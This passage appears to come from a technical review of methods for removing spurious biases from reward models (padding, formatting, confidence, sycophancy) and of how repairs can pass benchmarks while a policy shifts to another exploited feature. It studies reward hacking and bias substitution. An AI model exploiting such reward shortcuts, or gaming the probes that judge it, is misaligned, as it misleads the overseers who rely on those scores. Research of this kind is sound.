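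To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human label and both edits moved the score as predicted. GPT-5.5 then grouped the results. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six candidate biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's context
- adding neighbouring topics
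- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

DynaCF's edits cover padding and parts of the two tone features but not the other three features, so the search found plausible features that were missing from a carefully written list.

A sample of 50 pairs is too small to find rare features reliably. A feature that appears in 0.7 percent of pairs has a 30 percent chance of appearing in the sample. The human-label condition can also miss biases that people share with the reward model. If both favour a padded answer, they agree on that pair, so the procedure discards the explanation.

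### Turning discovered biases into repair data

For each bias, He and colleagues took 500 pairs from a Skywork dataset and had GPT-4o add the biased behaviour to the rejected response. A second GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better and did not show the behaviour. This left 811 repair pairs for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral-7B and 528 for a small Skywork model. They fine-tuned each reward model on its repair pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

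Each cell gives accuracy in percent before fine-tuning, after the control, and after the repair. The first two benchmarks test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
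| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the improvement, so most of the gain came from further training on good data. JudgeBiasBench provides better evidence for the repair pairs, which added 4 to 5 points beyond the control on the two older models. The Skywork model barely changed on either test. He et al. did not compare these repair pairs with pairs made from a hand-written list of biases, so the extra gain may come from the repair format rather than the search.

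### Recovering the core features directly

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, aim to train the reward model on core features alone. They assume that hidden variables, some core and some spurious, generate each text. They claim that, under certain assumptions, the core variables are identifiable as a group, meaning that the data determine them up to a reversible transformation. The method changes only the reward model's input and keeps the training pairs the same, so it is not a data repair.

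One version of the result requires a named stand-in for the spurious variables, such as length. It defines the core variables as the largest set of hidden variables that are independent of length. The main assumption is that changing the length changes the probability of every event that depends on the spurious variables. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness is not independent of length, so the method discards it as spurious.

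The other version doesn't require a named feature, but it does require several human labellers whose scores are weighted sums of hidden variables. If one labeller rewards accuracy, completeness and length, and another rewards accuracy, completeness and bold type, the variables they share are accuracy and completeness. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared variables can be identified from the data if the texts and the labellers' weights vary enough.

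For the shared variables to be the core ones, every labeller must also use every core variable, and no spurious variable can influence every labeller. The second condition is doubtful for length because preferred responses are longer in every dataset counted earlier, though those counts don't show that every labeller favours length. If every labeller does, the method keeps length as a core feature. RewardExplainer has the same limitation, because both methods can detect a bias only when people disagree with it. Ng and colleagues' practical method and experiments cover only the version with a named feature.

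Sparse autoencoders could also reveal features that a developer has not listed in advance. He and colleagues cite two projects that use them to find readable features inside reward models. A developer could apply them to a preference dataset, record which features are more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and ask people which of those features matter for quality. But this comparison would be a raw count, so it could not separate a preference for a feature from that feature's correlation with quality.

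### Combinations of features

Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, too many to write a rule for each. RRM's shuffled pairs cover these combinations automatically, because every response wins as often as it loses before filtering. This works only for combinations of features in the response itself, not for those that also involve the prompt, such as a preference for long answers to one kind of question.

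Changing one feature at a time reveals some combinations of features but misses others. For example, a reward model might give a long response with headings 1 extra point for its style.

| What earns the extra point | Original | Headings removed | Shortened | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and headings together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either length or headings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either edit alone reveals the first pattern, but only making both edits together reveals the second. DynaCF's edits for ordinary prompts each target one kind of cue, so DynaCF would tend to miss the second pattern. RewardExplainer also tests one behaviour at a time by design.

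Patterning can respond to combinations that nobody specified. For example, the refusal pairs that Wang and colleagues examined had an average weight of 0.27 when the answer was more than twice as long as the refusal, 0.67 when it was one to two times as long, and 1.07 when it was no longer than the refusal.

| Method | Named features | Unnamed features | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or balancing | Yes | No | Only those someone lists |
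| Edited ties | Yes | No | Only if the edits vary the features together |
| RRM's shuffled responses | Yes, if visible without the prompt | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Patterning | If the benchmark varies them | Only if they affect the benchmark's splits | Yes, on the same condition |
| DynaCF | If an edit removes them | No | Some |
| RewardExplainer | If they appear in the sample | Yes, unless people share the bias | Rarely |

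### Computation in common units

A forward pass, in which a model scores one response, is a convenient unit of compute. Training on a response takes about four units: one to score it, two to compute the gradient, and one because gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass to save memory. Training on a pair therefore takes about eight. Scoring an altered response without training on it adds one unit, or about 12 percent.

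Liu and colleagues report that DynaCF added 12 percent overhead to ordinary training on Qwen3-4B and 13 percent on Qwen3-8B. That would match about one altered response per pair, since four, the limit for most prompts, would add 50 percent. The paper doesn't give the average number. They trained with LoRA, which skips part of the gradient calculation, so the true average may be nearer 0.7. If this estimate is right, a typical pair is tested for only one kind of cue, and DynaCF covers less than its list of edits suggests.

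The reported slowdowns are ratios of throughput. For the smaller model, the paper gives 132.4 trillion operations per hour for ordinary training and 118.7 trillion for DynaCF. The unit looks like a misprint, though the ratio could still be correct. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to score a response of 1,000 tokens, so training at the printed rate would process only two or three pairs an hour.

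Methods that score data with a finished model need a larger fixed amount of computation, because someone has to train that model first. Margin selection then takes four units per tie, or 8,000 units for a pool of 2,000 ties, since DPO's margin requires both the policy and the reference model to process both responses. One DPO training pass over 5,000 ordinary pairs takes about 50,000 units, while leaving out 1,500 of the ties saves about 15,000. Selection therefore saves computation only if the biased model already exists. Otherwise, training on all 2,000 ties takes less computation, and it also gave higher accuracy in the experiments. Margin selection is more useful when a person has to verify each tie, because it shows which 500 to check.

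Influence requires about ten units per tie instead of four. It also needs gradients for 1,000 ordinary pairs and a separate set of ties to measure the model's reliance on spurious features. If the model has 10 million trainable parameters, the 1,000 gradients alone take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Given its results in the language-model tests, there is little reason to use it yet.

Patterning requires the most computation of these methods. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of B200 processor time to calculate the susceptibilities, and each new target then requires a full training run. Scoring a pair with 400 copies of the model takes 800 units, as much as training on that pair 100 times, not counting the computation needed to produce the copies. A developer can spread the computation across a model family by reusing the weights.

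### Rewrites, labels, lost data and tuning

RewardExplainer needs little computation of its own. Training a 4- or 8-billion-parameter explainer took about three and a half hours on one A100 processor. The language-model calls probably cost more. Testing four explanations for each of the 4,000 pairs, with two edits per explanation, would require 32,000 rewrites. The repair data for RM-Mistral-7B took about 3,000 more, of which roughly a quarter passed the checks. Kim and colleagues' length repair used about 19 rewrites per pair. DynaCF needs no language-model calls for its edits because they are simple text rules.

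Human labels take the longest to obtain. If checking the facts in a pair takes ten minutes, 1,000 pairs take about 167 hours. Fixed rules and model-based weights need no new labels, although someone still has to decide which features are spurious.

Deletion loses data openly, as when the filter for bold type and lists removed 57 percent of the pairs. Reweighting loses some too, because a few heavy pairs can dominate the average. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

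$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Patterning's three-target weights have a mean of 0.966 and a standard deviation of 0.563. This gives an effective size of about 75 percent of the dataset, meaning that the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over that many pairs.

Tuning can add more computation than the method itself. DynaCF adds 12 percent to the computation of a training run, but trying four values of γ takes four runs, or about 4.5 times the computation of one ordinary run. Patterning requires choosing a target as well as a strength. A simple filter has almost nothing to tune once the developer has chosen the patterns.

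### Checking and inspecting the repair

Testing a finished reward model on a named feature takes little compute. Scoring 200 matched pairs takes 400 units, the same as training on 50 pairs. Checking that rewrites preserved the content takes much longer, because someone has to read them. A person must read about 300 rewrites and find no damage to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are damaged.

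He and colleagues had two language models grade their edits from 1 to 10 on how well each edit made the intended change while leaving the rest alone. Telling the editor which phrases to change raised the average grade for edits that removed a behaviour from 8.0 to 9.3 with one grader, and from 8.4 to 9.2 with the other. A few edits could still have changed a fact without lowering the average much.

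A developer can publish a repaired dataset, and anyone can compare it with the original, count its features or train another model on it. Publishing the dataset also preserves rewrites made by commercial language models, which might produce different ones a year later. Fixed weights are just as easy to share, since patterning assigns only one number to each pair. Wang and colleagues used such a list of weights to trace the refusal problem.

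DynaCF's weights are specific to one training run because they depend on the order of the pairs and on the model's state when it reached each one. They are lost unless the developer logs them. A log of eight numbers per pair, including the weight, the margins and the training step, takes about 3 megabytes for 100,000 pairs. Other researchers could use the log to look for groups of pairs that lost weight unexpectedly. They could also train a new model with the logged weights held fixed, which would turn the dynamic repair into a one-time repair and test whether later models need the updates.

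## Overfitting to the rule or the detector

After a repair, developers usually measure the bias that they set out to remove. A low reading doesn't prove that the repair worked, because three things can go wrong without raising it:

- The model swaps the removed feature for another one that correlates with it.
- The reward model stops reacting to the edits that developers use as probes, but keeps the bias in forms that those edits don't touch.
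- The developer tunes the repair on the same benchmark that later judges it.

### Swapping one bias for another

Developers normally test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as those in RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution. A policy trained against the reward model produces different responses, which form the policy-induced distribution. Bias substitution occurs when a repair removes the reward for one spurious feature, the policy shifts to another, and true quality does not improve.

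To classify a repair, they compare a policy trained against the original reward with one trained against the repaired reward.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays level | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

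This grid shows only changes in averages, so a policy that became overconfident on half its prompts and underconfident on the rest could count as unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish among successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the exact quality of every test response. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test responses fixed and varies only the policy from which training starts.

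A small example shows the idea. Suppose a reward model adds up weighted scores for length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy affects quality. Suppose also that these features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ in the starting policy's responses. Training against the reward then shifts the average features by Σc/β, where c holds the reward model's weights. If a repair removes the weight on length, c_L, the average of feature j changes by

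$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{jL}\, c_L}{\beta}$$

The repair therefore lowers any feature that increases with length in the starting policy's responses and raises any feature that decreases with length. In the table, c_L and β are both 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
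| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark gives the same result in all four rows because its responses never change. The outcome depends on covariances in the policy's own responses, which the benchmark doesn't contain. The theorem covers RewardBench, RM-Bench and the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2. It shows that a good score can't rule out the bad outcomes, but not that these benchmarks usually mislead.

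Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on policy training as halving β. A repair that changes the scale can therefore change the policy without changing the benchmark result.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true reward and every listed spurious feature on the responses of both policies. The proof is short because these measurements define the grid. Applying it is hard in practice because someone has to judge true quality and list the spurious features. Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out a shift to any of those three, but not a shift to another feature, such as tables. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair from at least two starting policies, either with a short reinforcement learning run or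 with best-of-N selection, which samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

They demonstrated bias substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

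| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right and wrong answers by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a right answer carries higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects. The runs without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

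It is less clear that optimization moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. The length penalty may have lowered accuracy directly by cutting words that helped the model reach an answer, and the rise in confidence may have been a minor side effect. The grid would still class this as harmful substitution, because it uses that label whenever quality falls and a spurious feature shifts. Penalizing length and stated confidence together would help separate the two explanations.

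Fein and colleagues provide a plausible mechanism. They tested five reward models, including the one in this experiment, by adding the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, and hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. A policy under a length penalty can therefore drop its hedges without losing reward, since they use up tokens and the reward model already scores them down. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both papers, so the findings aren't fully independent.

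A preference for short answers could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

### Biases that survive curation

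Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose 26 million training pairs came from unusually careful curation. Besides the length and uncertainty biases, the tests found three others across the five models:

- sycophancy
- position bias, a sensitivity to the order of answers
- model-style bias, in which a response's score depends on how closely it resembles the writing of a particular language model

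Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from the trained reward models. For length, they averaged the model's activations over long answers and over short ones, and removed the direction of the difference before scoring. This greatly reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and position. It worked less well on sycophancy and model-style bias. They suggest that the features behind these two biases correlate with quality and with one another, so removing one direction redirects the bias. If this hypothesis is right, these biases would also be hard to fix by editing the data one feature at a time.

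### What the published repairs report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to show that mitigation succeeded. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The other thirteen did not measure a trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses.

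Many of these methods may work, since a missing measurement doesn't show that a method failed. But the survey implies that readers can infer little about other biases from a published drop in length bias.

### What carries over to edits of the data

Most of this work concerns edits to the reward. The GRPO experiment penalizes length during policy training, and the standard repair in the theory subtracts a feature's estimated contribution from each score. Data repairs act earlier and affect the reward less directly, so these results need to be adapted before they apply to data repairs.

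The limit on fixed benchmarks still applies here. In the three-feature example, the developer's method of removing the weight on length made no difference. Adding ties and retraining could produce the same new reward model, and the outcome would still depend on the policy's starting point.

Subtracting length from the scores leaves the reward model's estimated reliance on other features unchanged on the audit distribution, whereas retraining recalculates every weight. The formula w = 2Σ⁻¹μ shows how retraining can change those weights. Suppose length and bold type have a correlation of 0.5, chosen responses lead by 0.3 in length and 0.2 in bold type, and accuracy is unrelated to both.

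| Ties added | Weight on length | Weight on bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Length varies, enough to double its mean square | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Length varies, unlimited number | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Length and bold type vary independently, both mean squares doubled | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Adding tied pairs that differ only in length eventually triples the reward model's weight on bold type. The ordinary pairs still favour long responses, and once the ties stop the model from rewarding length directly, bold type is the best remaining sign of a long response. A test for length alone would show complete success, but a matched-pair test for bold type would detect the substitution in the reward model, without any policy training. Varying both features in the ties prevents the substitution, though this only works for features that the developer thought to vary.

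Repaired data constrains the reward model only on responses similar to those in the dataset, so even the removed bias could return once the policy generates different ones. Reward penalties don't have this weakness because they apply to every response. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, for example, still applies to a response ten times longer than any in the dataset.

RRM is less prone to this overfitting than most static methods because its shuffled responses balance every feature visible without the prompt, leaving fewer features for the bias to shift to. Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's guarantee depends on assumptions built into the data, including a causal graph and the rule that a response written for another prompt always loses.

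The clearest published case on the data side is OffsetBias, a model made by fine-tuning FsfairX on debiasing pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on six formats. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model preferred the version with the format.

| Format | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| Lists | 68.5 | 84.0 |
| Emoji | 15.0 | 28.0 |
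| Exclamation marks | 28.5 | 38.0 |
| Links | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5 | 30.5 |

Four of the six preferences moved closer to the neutral value of 50, but the preference for lists became much stronger, and a mild preference for an affirmative tone turned into a clear dislike. The average distance from neutral fell only from 24 points to 21. Zhang and colleagues say format bias remained because the OffsetBias data didn't explicitly target formats.

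The rise for lists is too large to be chance with 200 pairs, but substitution may not be the cause. The fine-tuning pairs could have favoured lists directly, or any further training might have had this effect. Fine-tuning FsfairX on the same number of ordinary pairs would have tested the second possibility. The result still shows that a dataset built to remove some biases can leave a reward model with a stronger bias of another kind.

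### Passing the probe but keeping the bias

A repair can also appear to succeed because it directly changes the quantity used to judge it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates how a finished reward model's scores vary with length across a whole set of responses, then subtracts that trend from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models on AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models all favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

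The two results are compatible. Suppose answers to simple questions average 100 words and score 0, answers to complex questions average 300 words and score 2, and length has no effect on the score within either group. The overall trend is 0.01 points per word. Subtracting it brings both averages to −1, which removes most of the overall correlation, but within each group, each extra word now lowers the score by 0.01 points. Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so it would choose the shortest.

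In the best-of-N tests, the calibration lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. It also lowered accuracy on school arithmetic by 3.6 points for one model. Balancing length across a whole dataset at once carries the same risk, because longer responses could still win most pairs on one kind of prompt and lose most on another.

DynaCF has a subtler version of the problem because its evaluation uses the same categories of surface edit that set its training weights. Liu and colleagues report that its reward models show smaller margin changes and fewer reversed preferences after these edits. But lower sensitivity to those edits does not establish that style no longer affects the models' scores.

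The risk comes from the pairs that keep their weight. For example, the formatting rules strip Markdown lists but would not strip a list written in prose with "First", "Second" and "Third". A pair that teaches a preference for that structure, or for emoji, would therefore keep its full weight.

The validity checks could make this worse for the most padded responses. If the overlap rules measure the share of the original text that survives, the 55 percent rule for ordinary prompts would reject an edit that removes all the padding from a response that is half padding, but accept one that does the same for a response that is one-third padding. The 85 percent rule for maths would reject any edit that removes a fifth of the text. Pairs with no valid edit keep their full weight, which protects content, as intended, but can exempt the pairs that most need testing.

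There is some evidence that DynaCF's effect extends beyond its own rules. Accuracy rose on the Hard split of RM-Bench, even though GPT-4o wrote the style variants in that benchmark. But RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, which the rules also cover, so this only shows that the gain carries over to a new way of editing the same features. Liu and colleagues tested leaving out the maths or code rules, but not leaving out one kind of cue. Training without the formatting rules and testing for formatting bias would show how far the effect extends beyond the features the rules cover.

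Tie selection also depends on a fixed transformation. Moya and colleagues make each tie by applying one known change to the preferred response. They measure reliance on spurious features by the margins on a separate set of ties made with the same transformation. A near-zero margin therefore shows that the model has learned to ignore this change in new examples, but a model trained on ties with blue diamonds might still favour red hearts.

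Choosing ties by influence brings the measurement even closer to the training data, because for language models it selects the ties predicted to lower margins on a fixed probe set. The margin rule doesn't use a probe set, but it favours the ties on which the transformation has the largest effect. The accuracy tests are better evidence for both rules, since they use ordinary pairs in which the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. But those pairs contain the same spurious features, so they don't test for a shift to new ones.

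### Tuning the repair to its own benchmark

Patterning takes its targets from RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues calculate the weights using all the comparisons in each split and then report accuracy on those same comparisons, so the test items were not held out.

The method has little opportunity to memorize individual test items. The reward model never trains on RM-Bench responses, and with three targets, the method combines only three numbers per training pair, using the same three coefficients for all 74,508 pairs. It could more easily overfit to the way RM-Bench varies style, such as the length of its concise answers or the Markdown that GPT-4o tends to write.

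An experiment with SteerRM, the inference edit by Sun and colleagues, shows roughly how much a benchmark's own material can help. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM raised Hard accuracy on one Llama-based reward model by 9.2 points when it identified formatting features from separately written pairs, and by 13.2 points when it used pairs sampled from RM-Bench. The extra 4 points may come more from a closer match in style than from memorized items, but neither benefit would carry over to a different test.

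RewardBench 2 is the main outside check on patterning, and its prompts and responses were not used to calculate the weights. But Wang and colleagues state that they consulted it when choosing the target and strength, so it served as a validation set. The reported loss of 1.4 points with three targets therefore probably slightly understates the true loss, since they could avoid settings with larger losses.

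The fifteen-target version's results look more like overfitting. Its weights raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points on Gemma 2 9B and 2.1 on Gemma 2 27B, but lowered it by 1.0 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. RewardBench 2 scores fell by at least 4 points on all four models. Swapped labels and the reduced weight of useful data could also explain that fall, so these results alone don't prove the weights overfit RM-Bench.

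RewardBench 2 also can't show whether the style bias is gone, because it measures general ability. Matched pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues would be a more direct test. A stricter evaluation would also split the RM-Bench prompts in half, calculate the weights from one half and test on the other, keeping all nine comparisons for a prompt in the same half. The 400 sampled copies of the model could be reused for both halves, so most of the extra computation would be retraining. The five training seeds don't replace this test, because they measure variation between runs and every run uses the same questions.

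DynaCF's tuning raises a milder form of the same concern. Liu and colleagues compare warm-up lengths, minimum weights and correction strengths on the same three benchmarks they use for their main results, and they describe no separate validation set. The warm-up length they adopted scored highest of the four they tested on all three benchmarks. The choice of warm-up length changed overall RM-Bench accuracy by only 1.1 points, so it can't account for most of the 4.1-point gain over ordinary training.

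### Whether dynamic methods overfit less

Dynamic methods have an advantage when a bias moves between features on the developer's list. In the example with length and bold type, ties that varied only length tripled the weight on bold type. DynaCF probes both features at every step, so a growing preference for bold type would reduce the weight of the pairs that taught it. Fixed weights can't respond this way. Continuous correction also weakens as the bias shrinks, which lowers the risk of overshooting.

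The case for collecting responses from the current policy is stronger, because doing so addresses the gap between the audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution. If a policy stops hedging and starts making confident errors, those errors will appear in the new pairs, and a careful judge can mark them down. The benefit depends on the judge, since a biased one can amplify a shortcut with each round.

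DynaCF updates the weights but not the detector, so it still misses any bias outside its hand-written rules. It also scores only responses based on the original dataset, so it adapts to changes in the reward model but not in the policy. Fixed benchmarks are therefore no better evidence for its results than for a filter's. Dynamic methods also tend to have more settings to tune, which gives developers more chances to fit a benchmark by accident.

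There isn't yet enough evidence to choose between these arguments. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a policy against their repaired reward models, and their other tests can't distinguish removing a spurious correlation from replacing it with another. Frequent updates improved DynaCF's RM-Bench scores, but on features that its rules already covered. The claim that dynamic methods overfit less is therefore reasonable for listed features, unsupported for unlisted ones, and strongest for methods that collect new responses and use a reliable judge.

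The missing experiment would compare the approaches under the same conditions. Starting from one language model and one preference dataset, researchers would train five reward models:

1. with no repair
2. with a static repair, such as ties made by a fixed rule
3. with fixed weights from a fully trained model
4. with weights recomputed at every step
5. with new pairs collected from the current policy

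Each repair would target only length and bold type, and researchers would tune its strength on separate data until all four repairs reduced those two biases by the same amount. They would then measure the untargeted biases toward lists, emoji, hedging and sycophancy. With 200 matched pairs per feature, only differences of about 10 points or more between two models would be distinguishable from chance, so the test would need more pairs than Zhang and colleagues used, and several training seeds.

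Finally, researchers would train policies from two starting models against each reward model, and have people who didn't label the training data judge the answers for accuracy. If the dynamic repairs overfit less, their policies should change less in the untargeted features and lose no accuracy for the same reduction in length and bold type.
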